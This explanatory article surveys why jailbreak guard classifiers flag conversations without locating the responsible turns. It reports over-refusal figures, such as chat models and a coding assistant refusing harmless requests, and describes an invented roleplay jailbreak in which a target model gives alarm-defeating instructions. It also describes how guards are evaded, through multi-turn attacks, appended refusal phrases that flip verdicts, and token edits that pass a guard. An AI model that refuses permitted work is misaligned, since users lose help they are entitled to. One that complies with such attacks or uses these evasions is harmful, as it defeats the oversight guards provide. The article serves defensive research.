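# Why jailbreak guard classifiers flag harmful conversations without showing which words or turns were responsible

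## What does a guard model report, and what would locating the cause mean?

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts, replies or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Developers place it beside the large language model it protects, called the target model. They train the target to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can still jailbreak it by wording the input so that it produces material it would otherwise refuse. Guards are a second line of defence against jailbreaks. Three widely used open guards are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Each returns a verdict on its input as a whole, without identifying the sentence, or the message in a long exchange, that was responsible.

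### Where a guard sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts guards by when they act. Some check the user's input before it reaches the target model. Others monitor the target's internal states while it computes a reply, which requires access to those states. Others check the finished reply before the user sees it. When a guard blocks an input or reply, the system returns a stock refusal instead. Checking the input can avoid generating an answer. Checking the reply means waiting for one, but it lets the guard classify the actual answer even if the request looked innocent. The survey also sorts guards by how much text they judge at once, which may be a single word piece, a whole prompt or reply, or the conversation so far.

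Whether a guard checks the user's input or the agent's response limits which text an explanation could point to. Llama Guard uses one model for both checks, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives separate instructions for each. When a developer checks the user's input, the agent's response must be absent, so the verdict cannot rest on a harmful passage in the response.

### What three guards return

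*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first Llama Guard model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the conversation itself (one exchange or several), and the required output format. The first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe". If it reads "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the user's question safe and the agent's answer unsafe, with the code O3 for criminal planning.

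Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so a developer can also use the probability of the first output token as a score. Llama Guard 4, a later version that also accepts images, still outputs a safety label and, if the label is "unsafe", a list of categories, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

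ShieldGemma takes one policy at a time. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team gives the model a prompt or a reply together with one written rule, for instance a rule against hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The model answers with the token "Yes" or "No", and the team turns the two likelihoods into a probability of violation:

P = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

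Here LL is the log likelihood of a token, T is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the result, and α pulls it towards one half. In its evaluation, the team set T to 1 and α to 0, so the probability of a violation is the likelihood of "Yes" divided by the combined likelihood of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a likelihood of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, that probability is 0.75. To reach a single verdict, the team takes the highest probability across all the policies, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as unsafe.

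WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a single model that labels whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. *WildGuard* justifies the separate refusal label with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A target model that refuses because it mistakes this for a request about violence has made an error, while one that explains the command has not. Both replies are harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes them. WildGuard does not name a harm category, although its training data cover thirteen, and the paper lists this as a gap.

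The usual term for these classifiers, "binary", is only roughly accurate, because some also return category codes, probabilities or refusal labels, and some newer ones use more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from 2025, adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, lists the outputs of the standard Qwen3Guard as this three-way label, a harm category and, for replies, a refusal label. These additions give the kind of harm, the degree of confidence or the target model's reaction, but none of them points to a place in the text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) counts Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma among the guards without built-in explanations. For a prompt that asks how to hack into an account and steal personal data, the paper's own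 guard returns the label "unsafe" together with the words "hack", "steal" and "personal data".

### Units of text and measures of accuracy

An explanation can mark tokens, spans or turns. Tokens are the smallest of these units, a span is a continuous stretch of text, such as "personal data", and a turn is one message by one speaker. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) represents a conversation as alternating user turns u₁, u₂, … and assistant turns a₁, a₂, …. The task is to score every user turn, and every token inside it, by how much evidence it supplies for the unsafe outcome. Assistant turns count as context but are never marked, because the aim is to find what the user contributed.

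Turns matter because multi-turn jailbreaks spread an attack over several messages. Wang and colleagues' survey describes some that split a forbidden request into less harmful sub-questions. Another, Crescendo, starts with a benign topic and gradually steers towards a harmful one. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) note in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that each message can look fairly benign by itself while the harm lies in the combination.

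Researchers usually grade a guard by its precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and its recall, the share of unsafe items that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Subramanian and colleagues tested their detector on 364 conversations, half of them unsafe, and reported a precision of 93.5%, a recall of 78.6% and an F1 of 85.4. That is about 143 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 39 missed attacks.

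Precision also depends on how common attacks are. The detector flagged 5.5% of the benign conversations. If only one conversation in a hundred were unsafe, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, roughly one flag in eight would be correct, and reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

All these measures depend on knowing the right label for each item, and people do not fully agree on it. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues report agreement on these whole-item labels (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.55 for harmful requests, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful replies. The measures also count a correct flag the same no matter which words produced it.

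### One conversation, three passages

In an invented conversation, a user takes four turns and the target replies to each. The user first asks for help with a crime novel and sets a rule that whenever the apprentice asks the old burglar a question, the burglar answers completely and accurately, as a real expert would. The target agrees. In the second turn, the user asks for a description of the town at night, and the target writes it. In the third, the user asks for a quarrel in which a gang member threatens to kill the nightwatchman, and the target writes some shouting but leaves the threat offstage. In the short fourth turn, the user says the apprentice wants to know about the alarm and asks what the old man tells him. The target replies with two sentences of atmosphere, then gives working instructions for defeating a real kind of alarm.

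A guard now receives the whole transcript and returns "unsafe" with the category code for violence. The question "Which part was responsible?" can mean three different things.

Suppose a reviewer deletes only the threat against the nightwatchman and runs the guard again, and the verdict changes to "safe". Deleting the rule about the burglar, or even the instructions in the last reply, doesn't change the verdict. The decisive text for this guard is therefore the threat, a violent phrase from a request in the third turn for an ordinary scene in a novel.

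Finding what made the target model comply requires a different test, because the target's later replies depend on what came before. The reviewer removes a passage and has the target write every later reply again, which is called counterfactual replay. The instructions still appear when the threat is removed, but when the rule in the first turn is removed, the old man only mutters something vague about wires. The rule made the target comply, but only in combination with the fourth turn, since the instructions would also be missing if the user had never sent it. Calling either turn "the cause" can therefore mislead.

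Harmful text begins in the third sentence of the last reply, where the scene-setting ends and usable instructions start. None of the user's four turns contains any. This point is the onset, and finding it requires a definition of harm but no experiment on either model.

The three answers are a phrase in the third user turn, a rule in the first and a sentence in the last reply. They can also coincide, since in the request about hacking an account, the words that change the guard's output could well be the ones that make the request harmful. Multi-turn attacks are designed to separate them, and the invented case exaggerates a pattern that researchers have found in real models. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about images, includes a case study of a dialogue with an openly unsafe framing. Anthropic's Opus refused well at the turn that stated the unsafe aim, but later turns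 could still pass as standalone sports-science questions if the model did not keep track of that framing.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) draws part of the same distinction. It separates the turn where a conversation fails from its "support turns", whose information the conversation later reuses, combines or puts into practice. To find support turns, a language model is prompted to choose only turns strictly before the failure and to disregard dangerous-sounding words. By that standard, the rule about the burglar is a support turn, but the threat to the nightwatchman is not, however alarming it sounds.

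*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, locates the onset of rule-breaking. A judge cites the assistant turns that break the rules, and the researchers take the earliest as the first offending turn and discard everything after it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token of a reply as the target generates it, so it could in principle place the onset inside the last reply of the example. Both methods locate offending text in the reply, but neither identifies the earlier message that led the target to write it.

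### Missed attacks, false alarms and correct flags

Which of the three questions has an answer depends on whether the guard was right.

In a **missed attack**, the guard returns "safe", so there is no unsafe verdict to trace. A reviewer can still ask which text kept the guard's score low (in the example, perhaps the talk of a novel) and, if the target complied, what made it comply and where the harm starts. Often the target did not comply. Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard on the inputs of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, and 96.7% of the attempts got past it, but only 22.0% produced a harmful answer from the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 22.7% without a guard. Most of the misses therefore produced no harmful answer, so there is no compliance to explain.

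X-Teaming is a stronger attack in which cooperating AI agents adapt their messages to the target's answers. It succeeded in 96% of attempts when Llama Guard checked the replies and in 95% when WildGuard did. The successful attempts produced harmful replies that could be traced to a cause, but again there was no flag to trace.

In a **false alarm**, there is no attack or harmful text and the target model did nothing wrong, so only the guard's error needs explaining. OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, was built to provoke such errors. In the same survey, one version of SelfDefend, a guard that runs a second language model alongside the target, flagged 22.1% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts. Developers need to know which word or phrase triggered the guard so they can correct the error. A tool that always highlights some "harmful passage" does damage here, because the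 highlighted text looks like evidence for a wrong verdict.

When a guard makes a **correct flag** on a completed attack, all three questions have answers and are easiest to confuse. In the burglar conversation, the guard returned the right label for a poor reason. It reacted to a threat in a story, and it gave the category code for violence when criminal planning would have fit. Every accuracy measure counts this as a success, and the weakness would show only when a later attacker leaves out the threat.

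What causes a flag also depends on the guard. Subramanian and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on 8,057 conversations labeled as positive cases in Husieva and Alvarez's collection of multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma 1,029, but only 255 conversations were flagged by both. So for most of the 1,700 conversations that at least one guard flagged, the other guard returned no unsafe verdict to explain, even though the text was the same and so was whatever had influenced the target model.

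## Why does the verdict come without a location?

A guard such as Llama Guard produces its verdict the way any language model produces its next word. It reads the policy, the conversation and the instructions as one sequence of tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on the tokens before it. By the last position, the model has condensed the input into one list of numbers, called the hidden state. From this list it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could output next. The verdict depends on the logits of the label tokens at that position.

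Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general form of the calculation that ShieldGemma makes with "Yes" and "No". For a guard with two labels, the probability of "unsafe" is

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

where z_safe and z_unsafe are the two logits. Only the difference between the logits matters. If z_unsafe is larger by 2, p is about 0.88, whether the difference came from one word in the first message or from the way the whole exchange fits together.

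The probability is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence was. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards and found that several, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. WildGuard had the best-calibrated scores for prompts, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points.

### What the training loss rewards

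Developers train a guard on examples that each carry a label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The usual penalty for an error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For an unsafe example with p = 0.88, the loss is about 0.13. The text enters this formula only through p.

Three imaginary guards could give the burglar conversation, which is labelled unsafe, the same score for different reasons. The first responds to the threat against the nightwatchman, the second to the rule in the first turn combined with the question in the fourth, and the third to the instructions in the last reply. If each produces a logit difference of 2, all three have the same loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit difference is p − y, here −0.12, a single number for the whole conversation that doesn't indicate which part was responsible. Training adjusts the weights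 in whatever way raises the difference, which for the first guard may simply mean responding more strongly to threats.

Other training examples can narrow down which cues a guard relies on. If a harmless story containing a threat is labelled safe, a guard that relies on threats would misclassify it and be penalised. Rao and colleagues included benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and *ShieldGemma* swapped identity terms in its examples, such as one ethnicity for another, while keeping the original label. This discourages a guard from relying on particular words. But if two cues always occur together in the training data, the guard can use either one without increasing its training error.

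Even if the data determined which text the guard uses, the guard would still output only a label, because that is all it learned to produce. A category code doesn't show which words were responsible either. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they sometimes removed every violated category from the written policy and changed the example's label to "safe". This taught the guard that the same text can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, but not which words broke the policy.

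### Labels for whole items

Annotators could mark the harmful words or turns, but they usually label whole items. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues kept only the first user prompt from each conversation they took from an Anthropic dataset. A Llama model wrote new replies, and Meta's red team labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe, with a category. Llama Guard therefore learned its task from single exchanges, although it accepts long conversations. WildGuard's training set has 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt-reply pairs. For ShieldGemma, three raters judged each example and the majority decided its label.

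A single label for a long conversation can also mean different things. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count any attempt as a jailbreak, while others count only conversations where the assistant produced disallowed content. Evidence of an attempt appears in the user's turns and evidence of a success in the assistant's replies, but neither kind of label records where that evidence is.

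Token-level labels are hard to get. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that labelling every token is prohibitively expensive and subjective, since whether a token is harmful often depends on distant context. A new safety policy would require relabelling. Their method needs no token labels, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but annotators disagree often enough about whole prompts to make the claim plausible. For their evaluation, they had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 replies, which they picked because the unsafe passages were easy to find. Developers can also generate token labels automatically by sampling continuations of a text, though these labels don't necessarily identify a cause.

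Benchmarks give developers little reason to make guards locate harmful content. Liu and colleagues compared guards only on safe versus unsafe, because guards and datasets define harm categories differently. The main comparison in *ShieldGemma* also merges all harm types into one verdict. Scores in these comparisons depend only on the verdict, so identifying the harmful words or turns cannot affect them. Experiments on multi-turn failures have also found that success at detecting a failure can differ from success at locating it.

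### How much text one verdict covers

Wang and colleagues call the amount of text a guard classifies its granularity, and they distinguish three levels. Token-level guards examine single words or small groups of tokens. They can pinpoint a problem but may miss harm that depends on context. Sequence-level guards classify a whole prompt or reply, so they can catch harm that comes from how its parts combine, but they give less detail about which part is responsible. Session-level guards follow the conversation and can detect attacks that unfold gradually, but they are usually more complex and need more computing power.

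Giving a guard model more of the conversation seems to reduce false alarms. In the survey's tests, a model counts as sequence-level when it reads only the prompt and as session-level when it also reads the reply. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmless but toxic-looking prompts in OR-Bench when given only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when given the reply too. The comparison is fairly clean because the model is the same, although a harmless reply also makes the decision easier.

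Wang and colleagues also found relatively high false-alarm rates for token-level guards and suggest that these guards lack context. The evidence for this is weaker, because it rests on two systems, SelfDefend and SmoothLLM, which differ from the other guards in many ways besides granularity. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to copies of a prompt and then searches the target model's replies for keywords. It counts as token-level, but it doesn't locate anything in what the user wrote. The result therefore gives no reason to think that marking words would make a guard raise more false alarms.

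Multi-turn attacks also succeeded against guards that read the replies. X-Teaming succeeded about as often against GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard, as against Llama Guard and WildGuard, all of which read the replies, and ActorAttack still succeeded in 10.7% to 22.3% of attempts. A guard that sees more text can connect the turns, but its training may never have required it to.

### Speed and shortened conversations

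Users may have to wait for a guard before they see an answer, so developers want guards to be fast and cheap to run. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of three Llama 2 models largely to keep running costs down, and the ShieldGemma team recommends smaller models for live filtering for similar reasons. A verdict takes one output token, while a written list of suspicious passages takes many, each of which needs another pass through the model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most guards added no more than about half a second, while GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before checking a prompt, was among the slowest. This does not prove that developers left out locations to save time. A guard could score every token in the same pass that produces the verdict, so speed is a stronger reason to avoid long explanations and repeated tests than to avoid marking words.

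The need to save compute also affects which text the guard receives. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trains guards on a compressed version of each conversation that drops the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages in a list. For Qwen3Guard, this cut the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. On a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, the share it caught rose from 54.9% with full conversations to 93.8% with a hyphenated list.

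The other results make that improvement hard to interpret. Qwen3Guard caught only 33.6% of attacks when the same messages were in a numbered list instead of a hyphenated one. Llama Guard's catch rate fell from 75.1% to 24.1% with hyphens. The main results also don't include false-alarm rates, so Qwen3Guard may have caught more attacks partly by flagging more conversations overall. Kim trained a separate version for each list style, and a 60-point gap between hyphens and numbers suggests that these verdicts depended on more than the meaning of the messages.

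A list still shows where one user message ends and the next begins, so an explanation could point to a user turn, but not to a reply. Kim drops the replies because, he argues, attackers express their intent mainly in their own messages, but he concedes that the replies may contain relevant signals, such as the assistant starting to comply. In the burglar conversation, the compressed version would leave out the replies in which the target agrees to the rule and gives working instructions, so it would not show where the harm begins. Researchers sometimes shorten the input for evaluation as well. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) compares a new defence with Llama Guard and WildGuard, but gives those two guards only the user's side of each conversation.

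### When no single turn is the cause

Even with better labels and unlimited computing time, harm would still be hard to locate when it depends on several turns together. In the burglar conversation, the instructions depend on both the rule in the first turn and the question in the fourth. Deleting one turn at a time therefore makes each one look fully responsible, although neither would have been enough by itself.

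Repetition causes the opposite problem. Suppose the user had stated the rule in the first turn and again in the third. If either copy were deleted alone, the other would remain in force and the target would still write the instructions, so by the same test neither copy would appear to matter. Deleting both would show that they did. A method that gives each turn a single score has to divide the responsibility by some convention, and different conventions can rank the same turns differently. The guard's verdict presents the same difficulty because it may depend on a combination of passages or on any one of several similar ones.

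One way to keep the combination visible is to write it down as a rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a monitor that converts each turn into simple facts, such as "the user asks for something to be carried out" or "the assistant gives procedural detail". It then checks ten forbidden patterns written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A pattern can have the form

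F(p ∧ X q)

which means that at some turn p is true and at the very next turn q is true. If p stands for a user setting a harmful objective and q for an assistant giving procedural detail, a match identifies a pair of turns. Four of the ten patterns concern a single turn and six concern neighbouring turns. Longer connections depend on facts that summarise the history, for instance that an earlier objective is still active. Every pattern requires something substantive from the assistant, so a harmful request alone never triggers an alarm.

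Li and colleagues report that the monitor detects multi-turn attacks better than representative open guards, which would mean that a monitor can identify turns without losing accuracy. It returns the exact turns that satisfied its rule. This explains why the monitor raised an alarm, but doesn't show whether the target would have behaved differently without those turns. The burglar conversation would also test how well the monitor converts a conversation into facts, since the user never states a harmful objective.

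### What is still recoverable

A guard's output doesn't include a location, but a reviewer who can rerun the guard may be able to recover some of it by deleting a turn and checking whether the verdict changes. For a conversation with ten user turns, this takes ten extra runs. Turns can also work together, so a careful reviewer would test the 45 possible pairs as well. Testing every combination would take 1,023 runs. If the guard returns only a label, the reviewer sees only changes large enough to flip it, while a probability also reveals smaller effects. These runs test only the guard's verdict, so finding out what influenced the target model still requires counterfactual replay.

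Researchers with access to a guard's weights can look for the location more directly. Fang and colleagues argue that a guard must register signs of risk as it processes text, before it combines them into a verdict, and that these signs remain in the hidden states of individual tokens. They extract the signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They take safe and unsafe examples, record each feature's highest activation in each example, and usually keep the 32 features that best separate the two groups. A token's risk score is the weighted sum of those features' activations at that token. The method requires labels only for whole examples.

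Applied to a Qwen3Guard model, the method raised the average F1 on three sets of replies from 77.7 to 84.3. All of the gain came from one set, where the score rose from 63.2 to 88.8, while scores on the other two fell by between two and four points. In the 300 replies with human markings, the method would have stopped the text at points distributed much like those where people saw the harm begin. This is good evidence that a guard trained on whole-text labels can hold information about where harm begins, but weaker evidence about what produced the verdict. Fang and colleagues chose the features for their correlation with the labels, and a feature can correlate with harmful text without determining the guard's verdict.

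Neither method can recover text that the guard never received. If a developer has removed the assistant's replies, as in Kim's compressed conversations, repeated runs and hidden states can still show which user message the guard reacted to. But finding the sentence where the instructions began requires the original transcript.

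## What would a location add to the verdict?

Finding the text responsible for a verdict takes extra work, and whether it is worth doing depends on who needs the answer. A developer wants to know what the guard responds to, and an auditor wants to check a block against the written policy. If the guard blocks a harmless request, the user wants to know what to change. The service's operator may want to remove one passage and keep the rest.

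These people may need different passages from the same conversation. In the burglar conversation, the developer should look at the threat against the nightwatchman, but an operator who deleted only that threat would leave the alarm instructions in the transcript.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A developer debugging a guard needs to see which words or phrases led to its verdict, even when that verdict is "safe". *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using WildGuard's training data, which contain 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half of these replies refuse the request, and all 10,651 refusals are labelled "unharmful". A reply can contain both a refusal and harmful material, but the training data include no such example. The guard could therefore learn that refusal language makes a reply safe.

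To test this, the researchers added a short refusal phrase to harmful replies, leaving the prompt and the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such phrases on each reply and, for comparison, three sentences without a refusal. The table gives the share of all harmful replies that a guard first flagged correctly and then labelled harmless after at least one of the three additions.

| Guard | Refusal phrases | Other sentences |
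|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second test set, the phrases reversed its verdict on up to 59.4% of all harmful replies.

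GuardReasoner's training data have nearly the same imbalance as WildGuard's. The two Nemotron guards learned from data with more varied safe replies, some of which offer other help or explain the danger. Refusal phrases affected these two guards little more than other sentences did. This supports the explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways, and the study did not train the same guard on each kind of data separately.

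WildGuard's separate refusal label would not have exposed the problem reliably. When an added phrase reversed the harm verdict, the refusal label changed with it in only 61.6% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 18.6%. A tool that highlights only harmful words would not have helped either, because the added phrase was harmless.

Once developers know which cue is responsible, they can try to remove its influence. Feng and colleagues searched for the attention heads and neurons involved and switched them off in seven of the guards, without retraining the guards. The average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on the unmodified replies fell by only 0.3 points.

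### When the prompt decides the verdict on the reply

For some faults, a developer only needs to know which turn influenced the guard's verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a guard's verdict on a reply depends on the reply itself. The researchers paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one, then had several guards classify the reply.

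The share of replies that WildGuard flagged rose by 30.8 percentage points with the unsafe prompt. The increase was 42.4 points for Qwen3Guard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3, 14.0 for IBM's Granite Guardian and 13.2 for Llama Guard 4. The rates hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and replies. A guard needs the prompt to interpret a reply such as "yes, that would work", so some influence is reasonable. But these replies were safe, and an auditor who sees one flagged would look for the fault in the reply instead of the prompt.

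The researchers' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, showed an increase of 6.0 points. It uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To judge a reply, it hides some of the tokens and predicts them twice, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe". The score is

s = log P(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log P(reply | prompt, safe)

If the words of the reply are twice as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", s is log 2, or about 0.69, and the guard assigns "unsafe" a probability of two thirds. The model uses the prompt as context but scores only the reply, which may explain why an unsafe prompt affects the verdict less.

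Lek and colleagues also moved the decisive harmful phrase to the beginning, middle or end of a prompt while adding increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1. For the guards that lost accuracy, marking the harmful phrase would explain only part of the verdict, because the same phrase could lead to a different verdict elsewhere in the prompt.

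In another test, they revealed prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recalculated the score each time. Scores from the other guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when a short fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. These jumps are weaker evidence of a fault than the position test's results, because a single word can complete a harmful request. Guards that give nearly every verdict with high confidence will also show jumps, regardless of what in the prompt they respond to.

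### Alarming words in harmless requests

XSTest, a widely used test of false alarms, contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt is a question about how not to "bomb", or fail, a school test. A guard that flags prompts just for containing such words would catch the unsafe prompts but wrongly flag the safe ones, so *CourtGuard* (2026) describes XSTest as a test of intent rather than keywords.

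Recent guards make few of these mistakes on XSTest. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* that their guard, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe prompts. An earlier guard, ARBITER, flagged 4.8%. The precision and recall they list imply that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 8 of the 250 safe prompts and missed about 40 of the 200 unsafe ones, and that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged about 17 and missed about 45. Both Llama Guard models therefore missed more unsafe prompts than they wrongly flagged safe ones on this test.

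WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, 94.6, among the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues compared, but it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which include a question about killing a mosquito. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%.

XSTest may also be a poor guide to how often chat models refuse harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked chat models using newly generated prompts and compared its ranking with those from older tests. It agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.60) but not with XSTest's (−0.16). Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

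OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. According to *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes harmful prompts and then rewrites them to be harmless but still look harmful, and several models filter the results. On a hard subset of 1,319 prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 29.4%. These figures measure refusals by target models, not flags by guard classifiers, but they show how often alarming wording can prevent an answer.

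Some of those refusals were probably justified. Zhou and colleagues had three experts check 150 prompts from the hard subset and 150 that OR-Bench labels toxic. The reported error rates imply that the experts judged 56 of the 150 supposedly safe prompts harmful. One such prompt in the hard subset asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. Refusal rates on this subset therefore overstate how often guards raise false alarms, but false alarms are still common. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 75% of the prompts in the sample that the experts considered safe.

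A guard may also be more likely to flag a prompt that contains more alarming words. Lek and colleagues tested guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) attributes similar errors in defences for AI agents to training data in which certain words occur mainly in attacks.

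### Helping a blocked person rephrase

A marked phrase would probably help someone with a harmless request most, because they could reword the phrase and try again. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this idea with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that still makes a program fail.

Their method splits a refused prompt into two parts, removes one, and sends the remainder to the target model. If the model still refuses, the search continues with the shorter text. If neither shortened version triggers a refusal, the method divides the prompt into smaller parts and tries again. It starts with sentences, moves on to words, and stops when deleting any remaining piece would end the refusal. For a question about how to kill a Python process, the search isolates the word "kill". A second language model then replaces only that word with "terminate".

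Across six target models, rewriting only the marked fragments ended 86.4% of the refusals on XSTest and 52.0% on OR-Bench. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 82.8% on XSTest and 63.9% on OR-Bench, but on OR-Bench it strayed further from the original meaning. The researchers also tried their method on Aider, a programming assistant, which refused 191 of 482 harmless software requests. Rewriting the marked fragments ended 121 of those refusals.

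The method needs only inputs and outputs, so an operator could use it on a guard as well. In a long conversation, the blocked person would also need to know which turn contains the phrase. Otherwise they might keep rewording their latest message when an earlier one triggered the guard.

### Checking a block against policy

Islam and Surdeanu argue that reviewers and auditors may need the reason for a block to check it against an organisation's policies, its ethical guidelines or the law. A marked word such as "kill" helps little with this, because it does not show which rule the guard applied. A named rule would help an auditor most, and Llama Guard's category codes supply a rough version of one. An auditor comparing two guards also needs to know which policy each applied, since Llama Guard and ShieldGemma often disagree about the same conversation.

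The auditor then needs a passage to compare with the rule. If the policy permits threats in fiction, the comparison would show that the guard blocked the burglar conversation for the wrong reason, even though the alarm instructions justify the block.

### Removing one passage

An operator who wants to keep most of a conversation usually needs to remove a whole turn or a longer span of a reply, since deleting single words can leave the harmful meaning intact. What to remove should depend on where the harm is and what made the target model comply. In the burglar conversation, the operator would remove the instructions from the last reply. If the user can continue the conversation, the operator should also remove the rule from the first turn, or the target may follow it again.

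Lek and colleagues tried automatic editing on single prompts. LLaDA-Guard hides one token at a time to find which one raises the unsafe score most. It then replaces the highest-scoring tokens with words that fit the label "safe". This continues until the prompt passes Qwen3Guard or the editing budget runs out. With the largest budget, an average of 60.7% of prompts across three datasets passed Qwen3Guard after editing. The rate was 99% on XSTest but only 17% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, so changing a few words was often not enough.

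The test compared this method with choosing words by attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token feeds into the verdict. The success rate was 53.0% with LLaDA-Guard's attention weights, only slightly higher than the 52.1% with WildGuard's. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from testing each token's effect rather than using a different guard.

A safe verdict after editing is also weak evidence that the prompt is still useful. In one example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. An operator making this edit would remove both the harmful request and what the user wanted to know.

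### Computing time and false confidence

On one Nvidia H100 processor, LR-Guard takes 70 milliseconds to reach a verdict on a single input. Its full output, which also lists any unsafe phrases, takes 505 milliseconds, and reconstructing its reasoning as text brings the total to 2,800 milliseconds. In batches of 50, these times fall to 25, 61 and 145 milliseconds per input.

An operator can also save time by requesting phrases only after an unsafe verdict. If one input in twenty were unsafe, the average time for single inputs would rise from 70 to about 92 milliseconds. Delta debugging is better suited to reviewing complaints than to live filtering, since it took about 11 model calls per prompt on XSTest and 18 on OR-Bench. LLaDA-Guard needs six scoring calculations for an ordinary verdict, three for each label. Testing every token in a 20-token prompt at the same settings would add 120 calculations,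 although many of them can run in parallel.

A clear explanation can also make people too confident that they know what caused a verdict. An annotator compared LR-Guard's reconstructed reasoning with its verdict in 100 cases and found 15 contradictions. A reader could spot those, but agreement in the other 85 cases does not show that the reasoning produced the verdict, because Islam and colleagues generate the reasoning afterward and never use it to change the verdict.

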